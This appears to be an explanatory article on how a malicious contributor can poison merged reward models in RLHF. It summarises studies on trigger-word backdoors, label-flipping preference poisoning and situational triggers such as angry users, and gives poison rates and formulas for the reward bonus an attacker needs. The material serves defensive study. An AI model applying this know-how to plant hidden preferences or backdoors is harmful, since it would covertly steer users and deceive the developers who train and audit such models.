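# Poisoning risks when reward models from untrusted contributors are merged

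## Reward models, merging and poisoning: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score reflecting how likely people are to prefer it. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer post-training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

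The judgements can come from people or from other language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing use of AI judges partly to the cost of trained annotators. Most RLHF methods assume that one organisation holds all the judgements. But sometimes several parties (the contributors) each supply preference data or a finished reward model, and another party (the merger) combines what they send and trains a policy on the result. A malicious contributor can then poison the result by planting a preference in it that the merger never wanted and that the policy will be trained to satisfy.

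### From pairs of answers to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Where the original predicts the next word, a small linear layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

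$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The data doesn't determine what a score of 3 means by itself.

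Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and this matters a good deal once there is more than one model. Take a reward model $r$ and add to it any quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

$$\big[r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Both models have the same loss on every pair, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them. One honest contributor's model might score answers to medical questions at around 0 and another's at around 40, even though both rank the answers identically.

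These offsets don't affect how a plain average ranks answers to the same prompt, because the average of several offsets also depends only on the prompt. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and the minimum become meaningless when models have different offsets. Suppose three models give a pair of answers, A and B, the scores (1, 0), (11, 10) and (5, 6). Two of the three score A one point higher. The median score is 5 for A and 6 for B, so B wins only because the dissenting model's offset lies in the middle.

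Their remedy is a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. Someone merging finished models cannot add this penalty, but can subtract from each model's scores that model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) centre rewards this way in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* before adding reward models together.

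Scale is a slightly different problem, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss. But once a model ranks all of its training pairs correctly, stretching the scores always lowers the loss further. The final spread then depends on incidentals such as how long training ran, as well as on how consistent the annotators were. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on the same synthetic preferences with the same number of updates, once on pooled data and once in federated rounds (explained below). On the test pairs that each model ranked correctly, the average gap between the two answers was 16.0 points for the pooled model and 2.4 for the federated one. A plain average of the two models would unintentionally give the pooled model nearly seven times the weight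 of the federated one.

The usual fix is to standardise, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It makes a difference who computes these and over what. In the system that Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, propose, each contributor computes one mean and one standard deviation on its own training data. That evens out scale among honest parties, but it leaves the prompt-dependent offset in place, and a dishonest party can return numbers on whatever scale it likes. *DARC* (2026) instead computes both quantities separately for each prompt, over all the candidate answers:

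$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \bar r_k(x)}{s_k(x)}$$

Here $\bar r_k(x)$ and $s_k(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $k$'s scores for prompt $x$. This normalization removes both offset and scale, and the merger can do it without trusting constants supplied by contributors. However, every candidate must be scored before any scores can be combined, and if a model scores the candidates almost equally, its noise is stretched to the same spread as the other models' scores.

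### Training the policy on the scores

The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the exact solution in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

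An offset $C(x)$ multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor and cancels in the rescaling, so anyone training on a single reward model can ignore it. Scale does not cancel, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The exponential also amplifies a planted advantage in the same way as a legitimate one.

### Why anyone merges reward models

One reason is money. Preference data are expensive, and more so when the annotators have to be mathematicians or doctors. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, looked for a way to give a reward model specialist knowledge without buying specialist preferences. They took a general reward model built on Llama 2 7B and mixed its parameters with those of a language model that someone else had fine-tuned for mathematics from the same base:

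$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{maths}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.35$$

The final layer, which produces the score, came from the reward model alone. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 79.6% with the maths model MetaMath and to 85.2% with another, MAmmoTH. Accuracy fell by about one point on the safety part and about three on hard chat questions. When the merged model picked the best of 16 answers to grade-school maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3% to just over 40%. Lin and colleagues did not train a policy on the merged model, so these results cover only ranking and reranking.

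They advise a $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.5, chosen on a small validation set. This value matters for poisoning because it determines how much influence the makers of a downloaded model have over the merged transformer's weights. Both maths models were public downloads, and a $\lambda$ of 0.35 gives their makers about a third of that influence. A merge with a poisoned model could well pass validation, since the validation set measures whether the result is better at maths.

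Privacy is the other common motive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, note that users' prompts and choices are sensitive, and that European and Californian privacy law may bar a company from training on them without explicit consent. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, mention organisations that withhold feedback data for commercial reasons, either as intellectual property or to keep a competitive edge. Such parties may still agree to share a model, or just its scores.

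### Four ways to combine many sources

**Pooling the preference data** is the oldest arrangement. Each contributor $k$ hands over its pairs $D_k$, and the merger trains one reward model on all of them:

$$\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D_k} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

A contributor's influence grows with the number of pairs it supplies, unless the merger caps it. The merger also controls the training, which is not true of the other three.

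**Weight averaging** combines finished models into one. The convenient unit here is the task vector, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines as a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of the pre-trained model it started from. With $\theta_0$ for the shared base model and $\theta_k$ for contributor $k$'s model,

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k c_k\, \tau_k$$

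Whoever merges the models sets the coefficients $c_k$. With $n$ contributors and every $c_k$ equal to $1/n$, the formula gives the plain average of the models. It also covers WARM, which averages several reward models, and DogeRM's mixture of transformer layers, which combines two models with coefficients 0.35 and 0.65. All the models need the same architecture and the same starting point, since otherwise their parameters do not correspond and the subtraction is meaningless.

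**Score averaging** leaves the models separate. Each one scores the answer, and the merger averages the numbers after putting them on a common scale:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, \tilde r_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

This requires running every contributor's model on each answer, but the models can be of any kind, including ones whose weights can't be averaged. *BaseReward* (2025), for example, averaged the scores of reward models built on two different vision-language models, then added a third built on a text-only model, which raised the average result on text tasks from 80.7 to 82.7.

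The reward models can stay with their owners. In *APPA* (2026), the server sends the policy's answers to every group of users and receives one reward from each group, without access to anyone's preference data. Lu and colleagues use a small routing network to set the weights $w_k$ separately for each answer. In practice, to save computation, their router sends each answer only to the model it rates most suitable, and that model's score becomes the whole reward. That answer then loses any protection that comes from averaging over many contributors.

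**Federated training** repeats weight averaging over many rounds. In round $t$ the merger sends the current model $\theta^{(t)}$ to some or all of the contributors. Each trains it further on its own data and returns the result $\theta_k^{(t+1)}$, and the merger averages what comes back:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \sum_k p_k\, \theta_k^{(t+1)}, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

The weights $p_k$ often depend on how much data each contributor has, and the merger may have to trust the contributors' own figures. Kim and colleagues ran 200 such rounds on actual reward models. Wu and colleagues average a classifier that needs fewer resources and picks the better of two answers without scoring either. Fan and colleagues average updates to the policy itself, but the procedure is the same in all three. Unlike in one-off weight averaging, contributors receive the merged model after each round, so a malicious contributor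 can check how much of its poison survived and adjust.

What the merger can look at differs a great deal between these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the merger can inspect | What the merger cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Every prompt, answer and label | How the labels came about |
| Weight averaging | Every parameter of every submitted model, and its scores on any test answer | The training data |
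| Score averaging, models held by the merger | The same, plus each model's score for every answer during policy training | The training data |
| Score averaging, models held by contributors | The returned numbers | The data, the model, and whether the model has changed since the last request |
| Federated training | Each contributor's update in each round, and how it changes over time | The training data |

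Contributors take part because their data stays private, but that privacy also prevents whoever merges the models from checking the data. Someone who could read the preference pairs might spot a few hundred odd labels, but these are much harder to find once they have been trained into several billion parameters.

### One malicious contributor in five

Suppose five contributors each supply a reward model for the same general-purpose assistant, all fine-tuned from one base model. Four contributors are honest, but the fifth sells an investment product and wants the finished assistant to recommend it.

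It could do this with a *biased preference*, where its reward model gives somewhat higher scores to any answer that recommends the product, whatever the prompt. The bias needs no trigger, and anyone can measure it by comparing scores for answers with and without the product.

Or it could plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or feature. On ordinary prompts, the fifth model scores answers as an honest model would. When the trigger is present, it gives very high scores to answers that recommend the product. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains that such a model is hard to detect because it performs as expected on clean inputs, which are what ordinary tests use.

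*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on merged language models, makes the same distinction from the defender's side. If the bad behaviour is unconditional, a defender who probes for it measures the same success rate as the attacker. If a trigger controls the behaviour, the defender's test inputs no longer overlap with the attacker's inputs, so the defender has to find the trigger to detect the attack.

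Some arithmetic shows what the fifth contributor is up against. Let the merger average scores with equal weights. On some prompt the four honest models put the better answer ahead by 1 point each, and the fifth puts the other answer ahead by $g$ points. The merged gap in favour of the better answer is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 - g}{5}$$

and it changes sign once $g$ exceeds 4. Averaging makes the attack more expensive, but it sets no limit, because nothing in the formula stops $g$ from being 40. (Standardising the scores restrains this, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum are rules designed to bound it.) A small bias matters as well. Where the honest models see nothing to choose between two answers, half a point from the fifth contributor becomes a tenth of a point in the average, and that tenth decides. With weight averaging the fifth task vector likewise enters at one fifth of its strength,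 but scores do not respond to parameters in proportion, so no such sum will say how much of the planted behaviour survives.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker that controls only its own task vector. It does not know the merging method, the coefficients, or the number and purpose of the other models in the merge, and it has no access to anyone else's data. It can make its contribution useful, so that someone choosing models on quality will want to include it. The attacker in the running example is a little better informed, since it may well know that there are five contributors and which base model they share. In a federated scheme, it also receives the merged model after every round.

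The merger knows who sent each submission and can use the weights to examine every submission and the merged result in full. It does not know whether anyone is attacking, which contributor it would be, or what a trigger might look like. An unusual contribution is weak evidence of an attack, because honest contributors can also disagree. Lu and colleagues describe two honest parties judging descriptions of the same driving scene, where one wants full detail and the other wants a short answer that names the hazard. Their reward models will contradict each other on a large share of answers.

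## What a poisoned reward model does to the policy trained on it

Users see only the policy's responses, so a planted preference matters only if the policy learns it in training. Researchers have mostly studied this with a single reward model or a single pool of preference data, without merging. In the running example, that would be like training the assistant on the investment seller's reward model alone.

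### The reward model learns a backdoor easily

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, ran an experiment whose set-up several later studies copied. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. The attacker wants a policy that behaves safely for everyone except those who know the word.

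To simulate this, they took Anthropic's public harmlessness data, added the trigger to a random share of the conversations and swapped the labels on those. They then trained reward models from Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured each one's accuracy on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the trigger. Accuracy is how often the safe answer gets the higher score.

| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
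|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) reduced accuracy on triggered pairs to a little over 40%. Accuracy without the trigger did not change, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Someone who checks a contributed reward model on held-out preferences before merging it would therefore see nothing unusual. Six other triggers, including one only a single token long, gave similar results.

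At 0.5% poison, the reward model's accuracy of 42% is a little below the 50% expected from guessing, and well above the 26% or so expected if the trigger exactly reversed a 7B model's judgements. The trigger therefore mostly stops the model from distinguishing safe answers from harmful ones, though it picks the harmful answer slightly more often. The reversal is nearly complete only at 4% or 5% poison.

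### The policy is harder to poison

Rando and Tramèr next trained policies on the poisoned 7B reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for this step. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then removed the trigger from the prompts and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5% of the preference data (about 2,100 conversations) was poisoned, ten times the amount needed to disable the reward model. The 13B policy was no more resistant than the 7B one. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

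Part of the gap arises because accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while policy training responds to the size of the difference. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's wrong judgements became more confident as the share of poison rose, so a lightly poisoned model gives the policy only a weak training signal.

The attacker also loses control over the answers. An annotator can label a harmful answer as good because the annotator is shown that answer. During policy training, the policy writes the answers, so the reward model can reward a harmful one only if the policy produces it. A policy that already refuses most harmful requests will rarely produce one.

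Then there is the number of chances to learn. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the merger would reuse the annotators' prompts for policy training, so that with 1% poison about one prompt in a hundred carries the trigger. This seems to matter a good deal, because the 7B reward models with 4% and 5% poison have almost the same accuracy on triggered pairs, yet only the second produced a backdoored policy. Going through the prompts twice made the attack work at 3%, though less well than at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about one harmful topic also worked at 3%, but the resulting backdoor did little outside that topic. (They suggest as well that RLHF may tolerate some poison because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. They didn't test this.)

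Earlier work concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poison, but later results cast doubt on this. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning instruction tuning and the reward model, separately and together. Poisoned instruction-tuning examples produced a strong backdoor, but PPO with a clean reward model then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. A reward model trained on data with 5% poisoned pairs had no meaningful effect on a policy with a clean start. The backdoor did work when both stages were poisoned.

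This is probably because a policy that is already poisoned when this training begins gives some harmful answers when the trigger appears, and the poisoned reward model can then reward those answers. Auditors who checked the two stages separately would have passed both.

The two studies disagree on whether the attack needs poisoned data in the first training stage. Rando and Tramèr included it for simplicity but note that their attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues found that the attack failed without it on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at the same 5% poisoning rate. The models and training settings differ, and nobody seems to have settled which difference is responsible. Either way, anyone merging reward models should know where the starting policy came from, even if they screen the reward models carefully.

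The assumption about prompts matters even more for merging, because a contributor who sends a finished reward model usually has no say in which prompts the merger trains on. If the trigger is a rare string and the merger uses its own prompts, the trigger may never appear in training, in which case the policy has no chance to learn the backdoor. The risk is higher when contributors supply prompts along with labels, as they do with pooled data, or when the planted preference needs no trigger.

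### Planting a preference without a trigger

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can flip labels but can't change text. The attacker picks one target answer and tries to make the reward model score it above other answers (promotion) or below them (demotion). To make the attack as hard as possible, the researchers promoted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest.

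On a set of 30,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness, with a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, the best attack had a 100% success rate in both directions after flipping 0.3% of the labels (roughly 90). Overall test accuracy hardly changed. So few labels were enough because the dataset contains many identical or similar answers, so a few flipped comparisons can cover most of the evidence about the target. The same methods did much worse in other settings. On two of three simulated robot control tasks, success was only a little above 50% with 10% of the labels flipped.

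They also trained policies on the poisoned language reward models, this time promoting a randomly chosen answer. Without an attack, the policy gave that answer less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. These figures come from a single run because of the compute required. Still, the contrast with Rando and Tramèr's 5% is large, probably in large part because their backdoor has to work on any harmful request, whereas this attack only has to promote one answer.

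A seller who wants a product recommended is somewhere between the two, since many answers could contain the recommendation. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment, an attack called *RankPoison* that was designed to make a policy write longer answers. Length is a realistic target because companies often charge by the token. The attack flips labels selected to make the reward model score longer answers higher while leaving its safety judgements mostly intact.

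RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels and raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens, while flipping the same number of suitable labels at random raised it to 74. A separate moderation model rated 7.4% of the clean policy's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison and 13.7% for random flipping, so RankPoison was both more effective and less conspicuous than random flipping.

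Before the attack, the reward model gave the longer of two answers the higher score in 41.5% of test pairs, and afterwards in 50.2%. By this measure, it went from mildly preferring short answers to having no preference. Its accuracy on safety fell by one percentage point. Few people would reject a reward model over these changes, yet the policy's answers grew by more than a third. In another test, the researchers targeted exclamation marks, whose measured frequency in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

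Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the whole preference dataset, which a single contributor normally can't. But a contributor that trains its own reward model doesn't need that access, because it controls all of that model's data and can make the poisoned preference as strong as it likes.

### How training amplifies a small bonus

The formula for the best policy, given earlier in words, shows why a slight preference in the scores can become a strong one in the answers. With the merged score $\bar r$ as the reward and $\beta$ as the strength of the drift penalty, it reads

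$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\bar r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the probability of one answer $y$ by that of another answer $y'$ removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\; e^{\left[\bar r(x,y) - \bar r(x,y')\right]/\beta}$$

Now let the merger average the scores of $M$ models with equal weights, and let one contributor add a bonus $b$ to its score for $y$. The merged score of $y$ rises by $b/M$ and that of $y'$ stays the same, so the odds of $y$ against $y'$ are multiplied by

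$$e^{b/(M\beta)}$$

The same holds when the bonus goes to a whole class of answers, such as all those that recommend the investment product. If the policy would give such an answer with probability $p$ without the bonus, and with probability $p'$ with it, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{b/(M\beta)}$$

With $M = 5$ contributors and $\beta = 0.1$, $M\beta$ is 0.5. If the starting policy makes a recommendation 0.1% of the time, and the honest models score answers the same with or without it, a bonus of 2 from the poisoned model multiplies the odds of the recommendation by $e^4$, or about 55, and raises its probability to about 5%. A bonus of 5 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and raises the probability to about 96%.

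| Bonus from one contributor | 1 model | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.7% |

Averaging helps, since a bonus of 1 that would dominate a single reward model has very little effect when five are averaged. But the protection grows only in proportion to the number of contributors $M$, so an attacker facing twice as many needs only twice the bonus.

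Rarity doesn't protect an answer very well either, because the bonus needed to reach a probability of one half is

$$b = M\beta \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This comes to about 3.5 for an answer with a starting probability of one in a thousand, and only 6.9 for one that starts at one in a million.

Penalties from the honest models weaken the attack more. If each of the four scores the recommendation 1 point below the alternatives, they cancel 4 points of the bonus, and a bonus of 5 gives the recommendation a probability of 0.7% instead of 96%. With a bonus of 10, the probability is still over 99%. An attacker can therefore promote something the honest models neither reward nor penalise, such as a brand name, much more easily than something they all penalise.

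A small reward bonus is enough to make an already common behaviour much more frequent. If the starting policy recommends the product in 20% of its answers about investments, a half-point bonus from one contributor in five raises that to about 40%.

All of these figures describe the optimum, and real training stops short of it. The policy improves by sampling answers and comparing their scores, so a bonus has no effect until the answer it rewards is sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.1% turns up only about once in a thousand samples, and training runs for a limited number of steps. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that longer PPO training made the policy more vulnerable to their attack, as did a second pass over the prompts in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The formula therefore describes what training moves toward, and it applies only to averaged scores, not to averaged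 weights.

### How much the outcome varies

Many later experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They are relevant mainly when the people merging models pool preference data. DPO seems to be the easier target. *SAFER* (2025) cites a finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that poisoning 0.5% of pairs can be enough to create a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100% success rate by poisoning 2%.

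Someone merging reward models can't rely on these numbers as thresholds, because the same attack can affect different models very differently. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran the same attacks on 22 language models. One attack tries to make the policy mention a particular brand or political topic whenever a trigger is present. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results varied just as much within one model, depending on the target. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 6 points more often than a clean model did, and Trump 86 points more often. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in some families and less vulnerable in others.

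A second attack, with 5% poison, was meant to make answers worse when the trigger was present. It lowered helpfulness far more than honesty. When the trigger was absent, most models in both attacks behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoned share of the data. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their fitted line gives a mention rate of about 0.3% with 1% of the data poisoned, 4.5% with 3%, and 79% with 5%. The exponential in the formula above would produce this shape if the planted bonus grew in proportion to the poison. If someone merging reward models notices a faint bias in a small trial, doubling the suspicious data could therefore much more than double the effect.

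Even without a separate reward model, a preference that a model learns doesn't always show up in its answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs taught models the preference in those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote on new prompts. One explanation in the paper is that DPO trains a model to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one, which the model can do without becoming likely to write the chosen answer. So the gap Rando and Tramèr found is not limited to PPO.

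### Triggers that are not fixed words

The early attacks used a fixed word or phrase, which a defender could hope to find or filter out. One test in PoisonBench suggested that later attacks might not need one. Each prompt stated a year, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only the pairs with the two latest years. The resulting models were also much less helpful when the prompt gave later years that had never appeared in training, while earlier unseen years had no effect, so the models had learned something like "from this date on" as the trigger.

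In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) took this much further by using a situation as the trigger: a violent request from a user who sounds angry, however it is worded. They generated several thousand angry messages, selected a varied and representative subset, and used it in the poisoned pairs. They then tested the trained policies on angry messages that were not in the training data.

On Llama 3.1 8B with 10% of the data poisoned, an attack with a fixed trigger word got harmful answers 87% of the time when that word was present, but 51% with unseen angry messages. GREAT got 86% in both cases. With 1% of the data poisoned, the fixed-word attack got harmful answers to 48% of unseen angry messages, and GREAT to 72%. The backdoor also worked on angry messages about topics absent from the training data.

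GREAT also worked with PPO and a separate reward model. On Llama 3.2 3B, it succeeded on 75% of unseen angry messages with 10% poison and on 66% with 1%. The result with 1% poison is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's 5%, although the two are not directly comparable. The policies attacked with GREAT were not very safe to begin with, and gave harmful answers to about 22% of normal inputs. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned only violent requests, a narrow attack, and used the poisoned data in the first training stage too.

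On a smaller model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on unseen messages, and five of the six existing defences tested left that rate above 70%. The most effective defence merged the backdoored model's weights with another model's and lowered the rate to 53%. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who merges models, but the result concerns policies rather than reward models, and an attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it. Language models used as auditors were better at spotting the poisoned data the more they were told about the trigger, but someone merging models wouldn't normally have that information.

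Triggers that occur naturally, such as a user's anger, also weaken the protection that whoever merges the models gets from choosing their own prompts. A secret code word is unlikely to appear in those prompts by accident, but almost any large collection of real conversations will include angry users. They can't simply be removed, because the assistant has to learn how to answer them.

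## Choosing between merged weights and combined scores

Anyone combining finished reward models must first choose between averaging their weights and averaging their scores. Weight averaging takes much less compute, because policy training then needs only one reward model. The poisoning risk depends on how much of one contributor's planted preference reaches the merged score, and whether the person merging the models could notice it.

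### WARM, step by step

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced weight averaging for reward models in *WARM* to reduce reward hacking, where a policy learns to write answers that score highly without being good. They weren't thinking about attackers. One team at Google DeepMind trained all the models on the same preference data.

All ten reward models started from the same pre-trained language model, already fine-tuned to write summaries, and the same scoring layer, trained beforehand while the rest of the network stayed fixed. Each was then fine-tuned separately, with the preference pairs in a different order and a slightly different learning rate and dropout setting. Some started from earlier checkpoints of the summary training, which made the models more varied. The ten were then ranked by accuracy, and the parameters of the best $M$ were averaged with equal weights.

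It isn't obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and two networks trained from scratch can store the same feature in different neurons, so their average mixes unrelated things. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model usually behave better, a property known as linear mode connectivity. In the form that Ramé and colleagues use, it states that for any mixing proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

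$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_2)$$

Mixing the weights of two models produces a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. This seems to work because the models share pre-training, which limits how far they drift apart during fine-tuning. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they share a random starting point. Anyone who plans to average weights should therefore send every contributor the same starting model, including the scoring layer.

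If the models have moved only a little from the shared base $\theta_0$, a first-order approximation shows what the average computes:

$$r\Big(x,y;\;\theta_0 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \tau_k\Big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_k r(x,y;\;\theta_0+\tau_k)$$

Averaging weights then gives roughly the same scores as averaging scores, but requires running only one model. When Ramé and colleagues tested this with two reward models, both methods raised accuracy on summaries from new sources by similar amounts, each less than one percentage point.

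Linear mode connectivity is measured by accuracy on a particular test set. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pairs, so a merge that includes a poisoned model could satisfy the inequality on those pairs and still misjudge every pair that contains the trigger. Someone merging reward models can therefore use the inequality to check that merging hasn't broken the model, but not that the merge is safe.

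### What WARM achieved, with clean and with swapped labels

The small gain in accuracy made a large difference to the trained policies. Ramé and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, then compared the summaries using the same large language model that had labelled the preference data. A policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single one. In longer runs, quality rose and then collapsed as the policies learned to exploit the reward model. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, though ten models gave no higher peak quality than six.

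When two reward models were combined, policies trained on averaged weights also did better than policies trained on averaged scores. Ramé and colleagues didn't train policies on averaged scores from more than two models because of the computation required, so their comparison of the two methods is limited to pairs of models.

In tuning, the averaged model worked best with a weaker penalty on drifting from the starting policy (a smaller $\beta$) because it was harder to exploit. Applying this result could be dangerous when the contributors are strangers, since halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling any planted bonus that survived the merge. Someone who lowers the penalty because averaging has made the reward more reliable may lose much of the protection against poison that averaging provided.

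A second set of experiments used training data in which a random 25% of the pairs had swapped labels. Individual models reproduced roughly a third to a half of the swapped labels. The weight average reproduced fewer than the score average, usually by a few percentage points. It was slightly worse on the training pairs with correct labels, but better on summaries from new sources. Policies trained on the weight average again outperformed those trained on the score average.

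This result doesn't establish resistance to poisoning, because random swaps are an easy case. They have no common pattern, so a model can only memorise them one by one, and each run memorises a somewhat different selection. A planted preference does have a pattern, so if it is in data that all the runs share, they can all learn it, and averaging the models leaves it in place. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this for unintentional errors, noting that if every model relies mainly on the length of a summary, so will their average. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) make the same point about averaging scores. Averaging weights or scores can dilute a preference only if most of the models lack it.

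### Why weight averaging loses rare features

Ramé and colleagues explain the swapped-label result with a simplified model in which each reward model handles one feature of an answer in two layers. The feature could be a recommendation of the investment product from the running example. The first layer detects the feature with strength $a_k$, and the second adds it to the score with strength $b_k$, so the feature changes model $k$'s score by $a_k b_k$. A reward model that has learned the feature has $a_k = b_k = 1$, and one that hasn't has $a_k = b_k = 0$.

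Let a share $p$ of the $M$ models have learned it. If the merger averages scores, the feature's weight in the merged score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k a_k b_k = p$$

If the merger averages parameters, it averages each layer separately, and the merged model then multiplies the two averages:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_k a_k\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_k b_k\Big) = p \times p = p^2$$

A feature that every model has learned keeps its full weight of 1 under both methods. If only one contributor in five supplies a model with the feature, averaging scores reduces its weight to 0.2, while averaging the model weights of two-layer models reduces it to 0.04. With $L$ layers, averaging model weights reduces it to $p^L$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that learned the feature, so three layers would leave 0.008.

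On this account, a feature that only one model detects gets weaker at every layer. Averaging the weights weakens its detector, and averaging that model's read-out layer with four that don't use the feature weakens it again. Errors that only one run memorised therefore fade, while anything that all the runs learned remains.

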